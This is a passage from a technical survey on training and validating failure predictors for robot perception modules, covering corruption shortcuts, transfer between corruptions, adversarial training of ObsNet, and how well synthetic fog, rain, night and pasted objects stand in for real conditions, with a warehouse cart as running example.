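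A more useful pair is two corrupted copies of one frame, with the same type and strength of corruption but opposite labels. For example, the developer could add a same-sized patch of mud on the lens to each copy, hiding the trolley in one and empty floor in the other. With noise, the two copies would differ only in the random draw, and the predictor might learn nothing general. Finding such pairs takes many runs of the module, and each pair adds only one new scene to the training set.

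Scoring clean and corrupted images separately reveals the shortcut without retraining or extra images, but the score for clean images may be imprecise. If the test set contains a fifth of the data, it has only about 20 clean failures. A predictor that catches 10 of them has a measured recall of 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 27% to 73%. A sample this small is enough to identify a predictor that catches none of the failures, but not to choose between two reasonable ones.

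The most demanding remedy is to hold out a whole family of corruptions. The developer trains on blur, weather and digital corruptions, tests on noise, and then repeats the process with each other family held out in turn. The test should measure how well the predictor separates failures from successes within the held-out family. If it compares failures under noise with successes on clean images instead, the predictor can score well just by reacting to anything unfamiliar.

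This takes four training runs, plus a fifth on all the families to produce the predictor that goes on the cart. Each of the four test scores comes from a predictor trained without one family, so the scores indicate how the final predictor might perform on a new type of damage, not how well it handles the familiar types.

Holding out single corruption types takes less work but makes the test easier. *BIRD* (2025), a study of how robustness passes from one network to another, trains on the standard corruptions and tests on the four spare types in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, including speckle noise. Each spare type belongs to a family that is also in the training set, so a predictor tested on speckle noise has already trained on three similar types of noise.

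### How well training transfers between corruptions

Most evidence on transfer comes from image classifiers. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort distorted images into 16 classes. Networks trained on one distortion handled it better than people did. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper (impulse) noise performed at chance level on uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, even though people find the two kinds of noise hard to tell apart.

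More variety in training didn't solve the problem. One network performed well on the eight image types it was trained on, including salt-and-pepper noise, and another did so with uniform noise in place of salt-and-pepper noise. Each scored only 11% to 14% on the noise it had not seen, compared with about 6% for chance and above 70% for a network trained on that noise. So even corruptions from the same family can be too different for training on one to help with another.

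Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) studied when training on some image edits improves accuracy on other corruptions, in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They measured how similarly two image changes affect a network's internal features, and trained classifiers with 512 combinations of simple edits. For 12 of 15 corruptions, error was clearly lower when at least some training edits resembled the corruption by this measure (rank correlation above 0.6). For example, training on images made by overlaying shifted copies of an image helped with motion blur, even though no training image contained motion blur.

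They then built a benchmark of ten corruptions that resembled the standard ones as little as possible but were about equally hard for an ordinary classifier. The table shows the error rates of an ordinary classifier and of three trained with edits meant to improve robustness.

| Training | Error on the standard corruptions | Error on the dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
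| AutoAugment, a learned mixture of edits | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix, blends of several edits | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian, patches of noise | 49.3% | 56.6% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on the standard corruptions. On the dissimilar ones, Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its advantage over ordinary training, while AugMix keeps more than half. AugMix uses a wider range of edits, so it is more likely to include something close to a new corruption. Mintun and colleagues also found that only a small share of the training edits has to resemble a corruption, and that adding dissimilar edits does little harm. This is a good reason to train the cart's final predictor on many kinds of damage, including some that are rare in the warehouse.

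They recommend choosing dissimilar validation and test corruptions, and they don't expect the four spare types to work well because those are too similar to the other 15. Sorting corruptions into families is a rough way to find dissimilar ones. In their measurements, frosted-glass blur behaved more like noise than like blur, probably because it shuffles nearby pixels at random. A developer who holds out noise should therefore hold out glass blur too.

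It is harder to find a corruption that newer networks have not already seen in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that huge collections of web images already contain noise, blur and compression damage. Networks trained on these collections may score well on the standard corruptions because they have seen similar images. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) offers the same explanation for why vision-language models handle many common corruptions fairly well.

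Li and colleagues created six image distortions that are rare on the web, such as rebuilding an image from small tiles of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical strips. They tested 58 vision models. The better models had similar scores on the standard corruptions but differed widely on the new ones, and the best models matched or beat the best human participants. These results are much better than the near-chance results of 2018, but the distortions are different, so comparing the two studies doesn't directly measure progress.

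If the cart's predictor starts from a web-trained network, it will already have seen noisy images, even if noise is held out of its later training. Its score on held-out noise may therefore overstate how well it handles rarer damage, such as stripes from a failing sensor. The artificial distortions could serve as an additional test, but warehouse cameras won't produce them.

All of this evidence is indirect because it comes from classifiers, which have to recognise the object despite the damage, while a failure predictor has to estimate whether another network has recognised it. A predictor that reads the module's output might transfer better than a classifier, since the output of a failing module may look similar under noise and blur. The developer has to run the held-out tests on the predictor itself to find out.

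### Failures from attacking the network

Ordinary corruptions take no account of how the module works. An adversarial attack calculates the small change to an image that will do most harm to a particular network. Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering Failures*, use such attacks to train ObsNet, a failure predictor for segmentation networks, because a good segmentation network makes too few mistakes of its own. For an image x with true classes y, the attacked image is

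x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(M(x), y)) · Ω(x)

Here M is the segmentation network and L measures its error. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the error. The formula uses only the gradient's sign, so every attacked pixel changes by the same small amount ε. The mask Ω is 1 inside a randomly shaped region and 0 elsewhere, which limits the attack to an area that might be the size of an unknown object. The largest ε in the main tests, 0.02, would be about 5 of 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

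The segmentation network stays frozen. ObsNet, a copy of it, takes the image and the original network's activations as input and learns to mark the pixels that the original misclassifies. If the original still classifies an attacked pixel correctly, that pixel counts as a success.

The attacks could also make the segmentation network itself more robust, but Besnier and colleagues found that using them this way reduced its accuracy. On CamVid, a set of street images, the share of correctly classified pixels fell from 82% to 74%.

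They tested ObsNet on images with objects that the segmentation network had never seen. The table compares versions trained with and without attacks.

| Test set | Unknown objects | False alarm rate at 95% recall, without and with attacks | AUROC, without and with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid OOD | Animals pasted into photographs | 54.2%, 44.6% | 0.891, 0.909 |
| StreetHazards | Simulated objects, such as a dinosaur | 50.1%, 44.7% | 0.897, 0.927 |
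| BDD Anomaly | Real motorcycles and trains | 62.4%, 60.3% | 0.817, 0.828 |

The attacks helped on all three sets, but least on the only one in which the objects really were part of the scene. There, the false alarm rate fell by only 2 percentage points, to 60%. The three sets also differ in their scenes and training set size, so realism may not be the only reason for the smaller gain.

On CamVid OOD, the false alarm rate depended clearly on the shape of the attacked region. Attacking random shapes reduced it from 54% to 45%, while attacking the whole image reduced it only to 52% and attacking scattered pixels didn't reduce it at all. Activations also mattered more to ObsNet than to FSNet. Without any attacks, removing the activations lowered ObsNet's AUROC from 0.89 to 0.74, while removing the image lowered it only to 0.88.

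*Learning to generate training datasets for robust semantic segmentation* (Hariat, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) retested ObsNet with a newer segmentation network. On BDD Anomaly, the attacks raised AUROC only from 0.877 to 0.882 and increased the false alarm rate at 95% recall from 19.5% to 21.7%. Training ObsNet on street scenes into which a generative network had drawn unusual objects raised AUROC to 0.969 and lowered the false alarm rate to 14.5%. These figures look much better than the original ones, but the two papers used different segmentation networks and may not have counted the same pixels as failures, so only comparisons within each paper are reliable.

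The result was different on a third set, RoadAnomaly, which contains 100 real photographs of unusual dangers, such as cattle or boats on the road. When set to catch 95% of the unknown pixels, ObsNet with attacks had a false alarm rate of 26.7%, compared with 45.3% for a simpler predictor trained on the generated objects. Hariat and colleagues didn't test ObsNet without attacks on this set, so some of the advantage may come from ObsNet's design rather than the attacks.

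Attack-made errors plausibly resemble natural ones. The attack pushes the network just across the boundary between two classes, where it may be confidently wrong, and an unknown object may produce similar activations. That would explain why local attacks worked better than attacks on the whole image. But natural errors also have causes that no attack reproduces. For example, the cart's detector misses the grey trolley because the image has too little contrast, not because it contains a pattern designed to mislead the detector.

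ObsNet may also have learned to recognise the attack pattern, a version of the corruption shortcut. The supplement to *Triggering Failures* (2021) reports that ObsNet can locate attacked regions, which it says is partly expected given the training. ObsNet's AUROC was 0.91 in a test with square attacks. On ordinary segmentation errors in unaltered CamVid images, it scored 0.90, compared with 0.84 for the segmentation network's own confidence, so it did learn more than the pattern. But the supplement doesn't give a score on those errors for ObsNet trained without attacks, so the attacks may have contributed little.

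Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022) note in *RbA* that methods trained on synthetic unknown objects often generalise poorly to real ones. A developer who wants to use attacks can check for a similar problem by training the predictor once with them and once without, then comparing recall on unaltered images at the same false alarm rate. It would also help to add training images with harmless patterns that have the same shape and strength as the attacks but random signs. The module will usually still be right on these images, so the predictor can't treat every faint pattern as a sign of failure.

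## Checking whether synthetic conditions stand in for real ones

A predictor that avoids the corruption shortcut can still mispredict failures in real fog, because the perception module may fail on different images there than in artificial fog. Comparing its failures on the same views in both would show whether this happens, but few datasets include such matched views. Most studies instead score many perception modules on both synthetic and real bad weather and calculate how closely the two sets of scores agree.

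The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the synthetic and real scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. If the correlation is high, modules that perform better in artificial snow also tend to perform better in real snow.

### Early work on the question

*Synscapes* (2018), which introduced a set of rendered street scenes, noted that when a detector misses a rendered pedestrian, the cause may be a real weakness in the detector or the rendering itself. If the rendering is the cause, the detector would have found the same person in a photograph.

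In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori and colleagues found that image classifiers' robustness to synthetic changes carried over little, if at all, to natural ones. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), Loiseau, Vu and colleagues agree that realism matters but argue that image generators have since become good enough for useful tests.

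Related work tries to estimate a classifier's accuracy in new conditions without labels. Deng and Zheng (2021) altered a test set in many ways and predicted the accuracy on each version from how far its image features were from those of the training data. Guillory and colleagues (2021) found such distances unreliable and got better estimates from the change in the classifier's average confidence. Both methods estimate how many images in a set the classifier gets wrong, but a failure predictor has to identify the individual images it gets wrong.

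### Standard corruptions and real weather

Agnihotri and colleagues compared synthetic and real conditions on 26 segmentation networks, each a different combination of network design and backbone (the part that extracts image features). All were trained on the clear-weather street scenes of Cityscapes. The synthetic test applied the 15 standard corruptions, at level 3, to other Cityscapes images. The real test used ACDC, a set of driving photographs taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night.

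Each network's score was its mean intersection over union (mIoU). A class's intersection over union is the number of pixels labeled as that class in both the prediction and the ground truth, divided by the number labeled as that class in either. The mIoU is the average of this ratio over the classes.

| Synthetic condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
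| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A straight-line prediction from the synthetic scores would explain 75% of the variation in the real scores for snow, but only 12% for fog and 7% for night (these figures are the squared correlations). The snow result is surprising, since the artificial snow looks unlike real snow. The night result is less informative than it seems, because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter, so there was little reason to expect it to imitate darkness well.

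Artificial frost predicted the scores in real fog better than artificial fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and fog may affect the networks similarly, since the frost corruption lays a half-transparent picture of ice over the image. The difference may also be due to chance. Even if the 26 networks were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the fog correlation would run from about −0.04 to 0.65. Many of the networks are versions of the same design, so the true uncertainty is larger.

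Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions overall. That is reasonable guidance for choosing between networks, but the 0.349 matters more to a developer who trains a failure predictor on artificial fog. The study also lacks a baseline using scores on clean images. These might predict scores under real conditions just as well, because good networks tend to do well on everything.

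### Street scenes from a diffusion model

Loiseau and colleagues included that baseline. They tested 40 segmentation networks trained only on Cityscapes, and made their synthetic images with a diffusion model, a network that produces an image by removing noise step by step. The generator works as follows:

1. Start from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public model that turns text into images.
2. Add ControlNet, a second network that makes the image follow a map of pixel classes. Train it on Cityscapes photographs, their class maps and automatic captions.
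3. Give the generator a class map from a Cityscapes image that was not in its training set, with the caption and a phrase such as "in fog".
4. Use the class map as the ground truth for the new image.

ControlNet's training data included no bad-weather images, although Stable Diffusion's presumably included plenty of foggy images from the web. Generating an image took about four seconds on an ordinary graphics card, and about 500 images were enough for a stable correlation.

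The team also tried SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, and two older methods. These were TSIT, a GAN trained on real bad-weather images, and a physics-based simulator that thickens fog with distance. The table shows how well the scores on each kind of synthetic image correlated with the scores on real photographs. "India" stands for a move from European to Indian streets.

| Condition | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | TSIT | Fog simulator |
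|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | – |
| Rain | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 | – |
| Snow | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | – |
| Fog | 0.77 | 0.89 | – | 0.82 |
| India | 0.71 | 0.93 | – | – |

These correlations are high, but scores on unaltered Cityscapes images already correlated with scores in real fog at 0.78. Only SDXL and the fog simulator improved on that. Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.77) did about as well as the unaltered images, and the standard fog corruption (0.70) did worse. The generated images helped much more at night, where their correlation was more than twice that of the unaltered images.

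The fog simulator did well for a method with no learned generator. However, someone has to work out the physics of each new condition, whereas a diffusion model only needs a new text prompt. That work may be worth doing for a robot that meets just a few conditions.

The standard fog corruption has a correlation of 0.70 here but 0.349 in Agnihotri and colleagues' study. The two teams tested different networks, and correlations tend to be higher when the networks range from very weak to very strong. A published correlation therefore depends on which networks a team tested as well as on how realistic the fog is.

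The correlation also varies by class. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 in fog, it was 0.73 for cars, 0.56 for people, 0.33 for poles and 0.03 for walls. For a robot that mainly has to avoid people, the figure for people matters most.

Generated scenes carry another risk for training. If the class map contains a pedestrian and the generator draws a vague grey shape, the label is still "person". Loiseau and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the scene's content stays the same. A few such errors hardly affect a ranking of networks, since every network is tested on the same images, but in a failure predictor's training set each one can become a false example of a missed person.

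### Realism for testing and for training

Loiseau and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion to paint unknown objects, such as armchairs and giraffes, into street scenes. They generated 23,040 images and hand-picked the 656 that looked most realistic. They measured how well the 40 networks' uncertainty revealed the objects. Results on the hand-picked images had a correlation of about 0.8 with results on real photographs on several measures, and the correlation was somewhat lower when all the images were used.

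As a control, they painted in cars, which the networks had been trained to recognize. The networks responded to these much as they did to real cars, so the painting process itself probably did not cause their uncertainty.

Hand-picking the training images made almost no difference. The team fine-tuned RbA, the unknown-object detector by Nayal and colleagues, and measured its false alarm rate at 95% recall on real photographs. The rate fell from 11.8% to 8.1% with the hand-picked images and to 8.2% with all of them. The result covers only one detector and one kind of failure, but it suggests that a developer with limited time should check the realism of the test images first.

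### Correcting confidence with generated scenes

The same team used the generated weather scenes to correct the networks' confidence. Their method, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw class scores z by a number T before turning them into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), summed over all classes j

If two classes have scores of 4 and 1, the network is 95% confident in the first. Dividing both scores by T = 2 lowers its confidence to 82%. The developer chooses the T that brings confidence closest to actual accuracy on a set of labelled images.

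Loiseau and colleagues chose the temperature T on generated images and then measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on real ones. The gap shrank for all 40 networks in rain, 95% of them in snow, 92.5% in fog, 90% at night and 72.5% in India. Choosing T on real images from the same condition worked better. The comparison isn't quite even, because they used one temperature per class with the generated images and one per network with the real ones. Per-class temperatures worked better than a single one for the more robust networks and worse for the others.

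In a further test, the team generated scenes for many cities and kinds of weather but left out rain, and every network's confidence estimates still improved on images of real rain. The benefit therefore probably came less from imitating rain than from showing the networks unfamiliar images of any kind, on which they were overconfident.

Temperature scaling also has limited use for predicting failures. With two classes and one temperature, it lowers every confidence without changing the order of the images, so a wrong prediction made with high confidence still ranks above a correct one made with low confidence.

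### Position trackers in rain, in winter and at dusk

Thomas and colleagues asked whether synthetic tests can be used to pick the right position tracker. DPVO did better under most simple image edits, while DROID-SLAM did better under every depth-aware corruption. When they combined corruptions in pairs, DROID-SLAM had the smaller error in 14 of 15 settings.

They then ran both trackers on real drives from the 4Seasons dataset. The table shows which tracker did better and how much lower its average position error was. The synthetic results are averaged over five severities.

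| Synthetic condition | Real condition | Better on synthetic images | Better on the real drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and altered contrast | Rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM by 17.96 m | DROID-SLAM by 16.40 m |
| Fog and altered contrast | Cloudy winter morning | DROID-SLAM by 2.27 m | DROID-SLAM by 5.15 m |
| Altered brightness and contrast | Cloudy evening | DROID-SLAM by 5.51 m | DPVO by 10.85 m |

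The synthetic tests identified the right tracker in two of three conditions. This is weak evidence, since choosing by coin toss would be right in at least two of three conditions half the time. The combined corruptions also favored DROID-SLAM each time, so always choosing it without testing would have worked equally well.

More realistic corruptions don't always predict real performance better. DPVO did better than DROID-SLAM on the real evening drive, as it had at every severity of the simple brightness and contrast edits, which were applied separately. Under the physically motivated low-light corruption, DROID-SLAM had done better every time.

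The design has other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. The winter morning only roughly matched fog. All the synthetic tests used one route, each condition had one run, and the real drives followed different routes with a different camera. The close agreement in rain, 17.96 and 16.40 metres, is therefore probably a coincidence.

### Do corrupted simulator images represent anything real?

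*DISPBENCH*, a benchmark for stereo networks, concludes that corrupted images from a simulator don't represent real conditions, and that driving simulators such as CARLA therefore can't stand in for them. If this were right, much of the work on simulated failures would rest on unrepresentative data.

Their evidence is limited. They tested four networks on corrupted images from FlyingThings3D, which shows everyday objects flying about at random. They could find trained versions of only two of these networks for KITTI, which contains real driving images. Errors on the corrupted FlyingThings3D images did not correlate with errors on the corrupted KITTI images.

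Two networks are too few to compare rankings. At any one severity, the correlation between their two sets of scores is always exactly 1 or −1, unless the networks tie on either set. Using several severities adds points to the plot but no networks. Each network also had separate weights for the two datasets, so the comparison changed both the weights and the images.

No test in the paper used real bad weather, because no suitable stereo dataset existed. The argument is instead that corrupted simulator images don't match corrupted real images, which do match real weather, so the simulator images don't match real weather either. The claim that corrupted real images match real weather relies on the 0.759 from the segmentation study, which concerns a different task.

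These two correlations also don't determine the third. If the first is 0 and the second is 0.759, the correlation between simulator images and real weather can still be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.65. Even a solid result for FlyingThings3D would be weak evidence about CARLA, which renders streets. The study gives developers a reason to test their simulator but doesn't justify abandoning it.

### Two fog sets with the same failure rate

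Even a perfect correlation between models would not show whether a model fails on the same views in real and synthetic conditions, which matters for training a failure predictor. Suppose the warehouse cart also crosses a yard, and the developer has 1,000 views of the yard in real fog and the same views in artificial fog. The artificial fog is a flat overlay, so it hides near objects too much and distant ones too little.

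| Obstacle in view | Views | Detector fails in real fog | Detector fails in artificial fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 500 | 20 | 180 |
| Distant | 500 | 180 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |

The detector fails on 20% of the views in each set. If a second detector failed on 100 views in each set and a third on 300, the correlation between the two sets' failure counts across the three detectors would be exactly 1. But at most 40 of the first detector's 200 real failures also occur in the artificial fog.

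A predictor trained on the artificial fog could learn to raise an alarm whenever an obstacle is near. It would have 90% recall and a 40% false alarm rate on the artificial set, but 10% recall and a 60% false alarm rate in real fog, which is worse than guessing.

The detector can also fail on the same views for different visible reasons. It might miss a distant trolley in real fog because the trolley has almost no contrast with the wall, while in the artificial fog it might miss the same trolley because the random cloud texture breaks up the outline. A predictor that learned to associate broken outlines with failure would score well in training but would not predict the detector's failure in real fog.

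*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for crowd-counting networks, keeps corruptions with similar effects on the models separate because two corruptions can degrade the same models without making them fail in the same way.

### What paired images show

A few studies have compared individual images. In *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021) used a GAN to generate synthetic versions of 500 Cityscapes photographs from their class maps, and ran one segmentation network on both versions. The network's scores on the real and synthetic versions of each image correlated at only 0.40, and at 0.46 for a larger set of smoother video. The synthetic score explained at most about a fifth of the variation in the real score. For cars and people, the correlation was about 0.7.

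They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish real from synthetic inputs using only the network's output. It did this easily, and was on average even more accurate when given only the network's errors, so the errors on synthetic images were recognisably different from those on real ones. Newer generators would probably do better, but these were ordinary street scenes, without the added difficulty of weather.

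In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) reconstructed recorded drives with a neural renderer and ran object detectors on matching real and rendered views. To measure what they call detection agreement, they scored the detections on each version against those on the other, treating the latter as the truth, and averaged the two scores. Agreement fell with distance, so the rendered images were least trustworthy for far-off objects.

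Fine-tuning the detectors on rendered images raised the agreement. This fix is awkward for a failure predictor because it changes the module whose failures the predictor has to learn. The team also had to leave out night and heavy rain, which are among the conditions a developer would most like to simulate, because no renderer could reproduce lens flare and spray.

High agreement can also mislead when failures are rare. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports that when researchers rebuilt 53 simulated car interiors in a real vehicle, the results agreed for 89% of the features they checked. If a system were right 90% of the time in both settings, and its errors in simulation were unrelated to its errors in the real vehicle, the results would still agree 82% of the time. The useful number is the share of real failures that also occur in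 simulation.

Overall trends may carry over to real images better than individual failures do. In *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024), hiding one car behind another had a similar effect in synthetic and real images, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the real images were composites of photographed cars pasted over one another, so this was an easier test than street photographs would have been.

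*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) used three vision-language models to judge how realistic artificial fog, rain, snow and darkness looked. The models accepted images from the best generative editor 3.6 times as often as those from the best rule-based program. The study didn't run a perception module on the images, so it doesn't show whether a module would fail on the same frames in synthetic conditions as in real ones.

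Only one of these studies examined why a network produced its output. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) searched for a small change to each image that shifted a network's output by a set amount. The pixels that had to change show what the network relied on. They did this for 96 pairs of real and generated driving images, with ten generators and three networks.

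Similar outputs were a very weak sign that a network had relied on similar evidence. On scenes the generators had not trained on, the rank correlation between output agreement and difference in evidence was between −0.02 and −0.07 for the three networks. In 426 of 2,880 cases, the generated image ranked high for appearance and output agreement but also for difference in evidence. That count depends on the cutoff the team chose, and such maps of evidence are noisy. Even so, a developer can't assume from matching outputs that a network relied on the same evidence.

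ACDC would allow a much more direct test, because it includes clear-weather photographs of the same places. Researchers could add artificial fog to those photographs and compare the failures with those in real fog at each place. The traffic would differ between visits, but the buildings, poles and road would stay the same. Neither Agnihotri and colleagues nor Loiseau and colleagues did this, because both started from Cityscapes scenes.

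### A check on a small real sample

The developer of the warehouse cart can control the scene, so a paired test is easy to run. Dim light is a good condition to start with because it only requires turning down the lamps.

1. Put trolleys and other obstacles in fixed places. Drive the cart along a marked route once in normal light and twice in dim light, at the same speed.
2. Match the frames by position. Choose 200 well-separated views on which the detector succeeds in normal light, because a view that always fails would make the agreement look better than it is.
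3. Darken the normal-light frames with exactly the program that produced the training images.
4. Run the frozen detector on every version and compare the failures view by view.

Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Fails in artificial dim light | Succeeds in artificial dim light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in real dim light | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Succeeds in real dim light | 20 | 130 | 150 |
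| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The artificial version reproduces only 30 of the 50 real failures (60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 72%). A developer who compared only the failure rates would miss this mismatch, because both are 25%. If the two sets of failures were unrelated, the program would reproduce about 25% of the real ones by chance, so it does capture part of the effect of dim light. Of the 50 artificial failures, 20 don't happen in real dim light and would be wrong labels in the training set.

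The second drive in dim light shows how much agreement to expect. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) recommends first comparing real images with each other, since even those differ a little. If 43 of the 50 failures recur on the second drive, the realistic target is 86%, and the program falls well short of it.

If the detector rarely fails outright, the developer can use a graded score. Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, match each object in a photograph with its synthetic twin, measure how well the detector's box fits each one, and average the differences. For rocks on mock lunar terrain, the average difference was 0.23 with a general-purpose model of how surfaces reflect light and 0.32 with one designed for lunar soil. The test showed that the more specialised model gave a worse match.

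Synthetic images can differ from real ones in ways that don't affect safety. In *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) require only that both lead to the same safety-relevant mistakes. For example, a pedestrian 200 metres from a slow car can look wrong without making the test less useful for safety. When comparing real and synthetic images for the cart, the developer could count only obstacles that the cart would reach within a few seconds.

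The 20 real failures that the program missed are the most important to examine. If 15 of them happened in turns, the camera probably lengthened its exposure in the dim light, and the program needs to add motion blur. For the 30 shared failures, the developer can restore the trolley's normal contrast in both versions and run the detector again. If it finds the trolley in both, low contrast caused both failures. If it finds the trolley in only one, the failures have different causes, and the predictor may be learning a cue that real dim light doesn't produce.

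After changing the program, the developer should repeat the comparison at new positions, because a program adjusted to fit the first 200 views will match them better than it matches the rest of the warehouse.

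## Tests on real failures in driving and navigation

Comparing artificial and real failures view by view tests the training data. To test the failure predictor itself, a team would train it on corrupted or simulated images, run it on real recordings in which failures occurred naturally, and compare its recall and false alarm rate with those obtained from the perception module's own confidence.

Hardly any study does all of this, although there is plenty of research on the gap between simulation and reality. The review *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) counts 105 studies on perception, 56 of them on cameras. One of them compares an object detector's performance on simulated and real footage. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a limited set of tests with a physical vehicle, in which perception got worse largely as expected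 from the simulations. Such results don't show whether a failure predictor would have raised an alarm.

The tests below come closer, but each falls short because either the predictor didn't learn from manufactured failures or the failures it was tested on were arranged.

### Manufactured errors and real unknown objects

Besnier and colleagues came closest to a direct test with ObsNet, the predictor they trained on attacked images. Training on the attacks improved it only slightly on real photographs of motorcycles and trains. Its advantage over the segmentation network's plain confidence also shrank on these photographs.

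| Test set | Unknown objects | AUROC, plain confidence | AUROC, ObsNet with attacks | False alarm rate at 95% recall, plain confidence | False alarm rate at 95% recall, ObsNet with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid OOD | Pasted in | 0.832 | 0.909 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| StreetHazards | Simulated | 0.808 | 0.927 | 65.5% | 44.7% |
| BDD Anomaly | Real | 0.801 | 0.828 | 63.5% | 60.3% |

ObsNet cut the false alarm rate by about 21 percentage points on the two artificial sets but by 3 on the real one, and the attacks account for about 2 of those 3 points. An ensemble of three segmentation networks matched ObsNet's false alarm rate of 60.3% on the real set. ObsNet's remaining advantage over the ensemble is speed, since it needs only one extra network pass per image.

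Besnier and colleagues partly engineered even these failures. The photographs are real, but they removed every image with a motorcycle or a train from the training set, so the segmentation network had no correct class for those objects. A robot will also meet unknown objects, but it will miss familiar ones too, as the warehouse cart does with its grey trolley.

Hariat and colleagues got a more favourable result on the same photographs. Training ObsNet on generated unusual objects improved it much more than training it on attacks. Manufactured failures can therefore help a lot on real images, at least when they are the same general kind as the failures in the test. The result covers only unknown objects, so it isn't evidence about fog, blur or dirt.

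### Pasted-in and real obstacles

Several benchmarks contain both pasted-in and real obstacles, so they can show whether a method that finds one kind also finds the other. For *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) pasted animals, furniture and other objects into Cityscapes street scenes, and added real photographs of small road obstacles from the existing Lost & Found dataset. They scored a range of methods on both, and included the real photographs partly to expose methods that detect the pasting instead of the object.

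Fishyscapes Web, one of their pasted sets, changes every few months. Between March and June 2019, the team added motion blur, blur that depends on position in the image, and the glow of overexposed areas to make the pasting more realistic. They also changed how they matched the colours. The table shows the share of normal pixels that four of the methods wrongly flagged when set to catch 95% of the pixels on unknown objects.

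| Method | Pasted, fixed set | Pasted, March | Pasted, June | Real obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 39.8% | 33.6% | 38.1% | 44.8% |
| Dropout uncertainty | 15.5% | 15.9% | 15.3% | 38.5% |
| Feature density | 17.4% | 9.3% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Extra "unknown" class | 19.4% | 13.3% | 14.7% | 22.1% |

Dropout uncertainty is how much the network's outputs vary when it is run several times with random parts switched off. Feature density measures how unusual the network's activations are compared with those on its training images. The last method trains the network to recognize an extra class, using the parts of Cityscapes scenes that fit none of the normal classes.

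Feature density was the best of the four methods on the March set, with a false alarm rate of 9.3%. On the June set its rate was five times as high, almost the same as on real obstacles, where it did worse than plain confidence. The June set also contained new objects, but these hardly affected the other three methods. Feature density had probably been responding to traces of the pasting, and Blum and colleagues likewise blame its sensitivity to visual appearance.

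None of these four methods trained on pasted objects. A predictor trained on them would have even more opportunity to learn the traces. The cart's developer could guard against this by also pasting in trolleys that the detector finds, so that a pasted edge doesn't always mean failure.

But better pasting doesn't close the whole gap. Dropout uncertainty was unaffected by the June changes, yet its false alarm rate more than doubled on real obstacles. The real scenes also differ in setting, with housing areas, industrial areas and car parks. Their obstacles are much smaller, covering about 0.3% of the pixels, compared with 2.5% in the fixed pasted set.

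Real obstacles also differ between datasets. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), another benchmark of real photographs, unknown objects cover 13.8% of the pixels, compared with 0.23% for the Lost & Found obstacles in the Fishyscapes validation set. A good score on one set of real obstacles is therefore weak evidence of how a predictor will do on another, especially for a robot that has to notice small objects on the floor.

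*The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports a more recent comparison that also covers weather. Each of the nearly 100 competition entries had to supply a class and a confidence for every pixel. The organisers scored the entries on real images of weather from ACDC and of unknown objects from *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, and on four sets of altered Cityscapes images. One of the altered sets consists of the 656 scenes with painted-in objects that Loiseau and colleagues picked by hand. The table shows how closely the entries' scores on each altered set correlated with their scores on the real sets.

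| Altered set | Real fog | Real night | Real rain | Real snow | Real unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on the lens | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Lens flare | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Random textures for road and pavement | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| Painted-in objects | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Scores on artificial raindrops predicted scores in real rain less well than scores on lens flare or a random road surface did. The high correlations therefore probably reflect each entry's general quality much more than any likeness between artificial and real rain. The scores also combine segmentation accuracy with the quality of the confidence estimates, so a high correlation doesn't mean the errors were equally easy to detect.

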